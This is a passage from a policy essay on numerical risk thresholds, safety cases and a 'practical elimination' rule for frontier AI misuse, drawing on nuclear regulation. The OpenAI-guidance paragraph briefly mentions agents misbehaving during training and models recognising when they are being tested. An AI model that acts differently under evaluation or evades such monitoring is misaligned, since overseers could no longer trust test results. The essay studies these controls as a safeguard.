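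Murray and colleagues argue that a numerical prediction is easier to prove wrong than a verbal one. If a model predicts ten times the damage and nothing changes in the real world, its authors have to revise it, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is consistent with almost any outcome. Breaking a scenario into stages also shows a developer which barrier matters most and which test would reduce the uncertainty most.

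*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cybercrime, where there is more data. The study used nine cybersecurity experts for one scenario and language models as substitute experts for others. As a check, the team altered three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. His objections show that he was paying attention, but not that the other nine probabilities were correct.

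Anterola and colleagues' own cybercrime model supports a modest version of the case. It suggests that public access to the most capable models could add about $68 billion a year in damage, but many of the inputs were chosen by judgment. They defend only the weaker claim that the damage would exceed $1 billion, which holds even if total cybercrime is a fifth of their starting estimate. When they applied the same approach to biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to set any numerical threshold.

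### The case against

Experts from AI companies, government and the nuclear and aviation industries discussed numerical limits at the AI Action Summit in 2025. The OECD's account lists three main objections. Frontier systems are new and keep changing, so there is little data on past incidents. They are also general-purpose, which makes it hard to list the ways they could cause harm. Finally, a precise-looking number can hide the value judgments behind it.

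Someone at the meeting replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair answer to the complaint about novelty, but early reactor analysts had some advantages. Pumps and valves already had failure records in other industries, and a reactor's design did not change every few months. Even so, the Lewis review found that the uncertainty ranges in the first large study were too narrow.

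Ziosi and colleagues also warn that numbers can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. The SaferAI method is known to be biased towards low estimates. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it probably underestimates total risk where rare, extreme outcomes dominate, and that their choice of scenarios leans towards historically common ones. These biases may matter little for ordinary cybercrime, but they are serious when applying a cutoff to rare and unprecedented events.

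The two positions are compatible if it is clear what the risk estimate is used for. A rough model can justify stronger safeguards when even a cautious estimate comes out high, and it can show which barrier to strengthen. But dropping a scenario requires confidence in the upper end of the range, where the evidence is weakest, so a rough model cannot yet justify it.

### A rule modelled on practical elimination

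Regulators could avoid the need for a cutoff by borrowing from practical elimination, which starts from the worst outcomes instead of the estimated frequencies. A rule for AI might have these parts:

1. An outside body lists the outcomes that developers must rule out, such as an epidemic started with a model's help.
2. Before training or releasing a model, the developer shows for each outcome that the model cannot contribute to it, or that several independent safeguards make it extremely unlikely.
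3. A low estimate does not excuse the developer from adding a further safeguard that is reasonably practicable.
4. The argument lapses when the model, its tools or the people with access to it change.
5. Governments still prepare for the outcome, for example by screening orders for genetic material and watching for outbreaks.

The developer would present its argument as a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north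 star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers following the guidelines should monitor agents live, keep records that nobody can alter, and use a system that automatically pauses a run when an agent misbehaves. They should also measure how often models recognise tests and set a level at which further progress is blocked, which would help with the problem that undermines the 3/n calculation. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company, so they would not settle the biological scenario. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

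Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, later proposed that every company should prove its safeguards adequate before any of its models passes an agreed capability limit. InfoCom notes that they left open who would enforce the limits. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. A common limit needs a measurement that a regulator can repeat, but OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published.

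If a safety case depends on 20 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 82%. For the whole case to have less than a 1 in a million chance of failing, each claim could have at most about a 1 in 20 million chance of being false. Ord and colleagues' formula adds to a risk estimate the doubt about whether its argument is sound, and this doubt would therefore dominate any figure an AI developer could honestly offer today.

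A strict version of the rule might stop companies from offering the most capable models to the public, since they could not show with high confidence that every safeguard would hold. Companies would object that no new technology has met this standard and that the public would lose medical and scientific benefits. Those benefits are a reason to tolerate some risk openly, with a regulator weighing the benefits against the risk. A looser version that let developers decide what counted as "extremely unlikely" would repeat the AEC's treatment of Class 9 accidents.

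Until the evidence improves, regulators could treat the biological scenario the way the IAEA treats a melted core, which designers must provide for no matter how unlikely they have made it. An AI developer would have to assume that a dangerous group will get past its filters, and then show how it would notice, how quickly it could cut off access, and whom it would warn.
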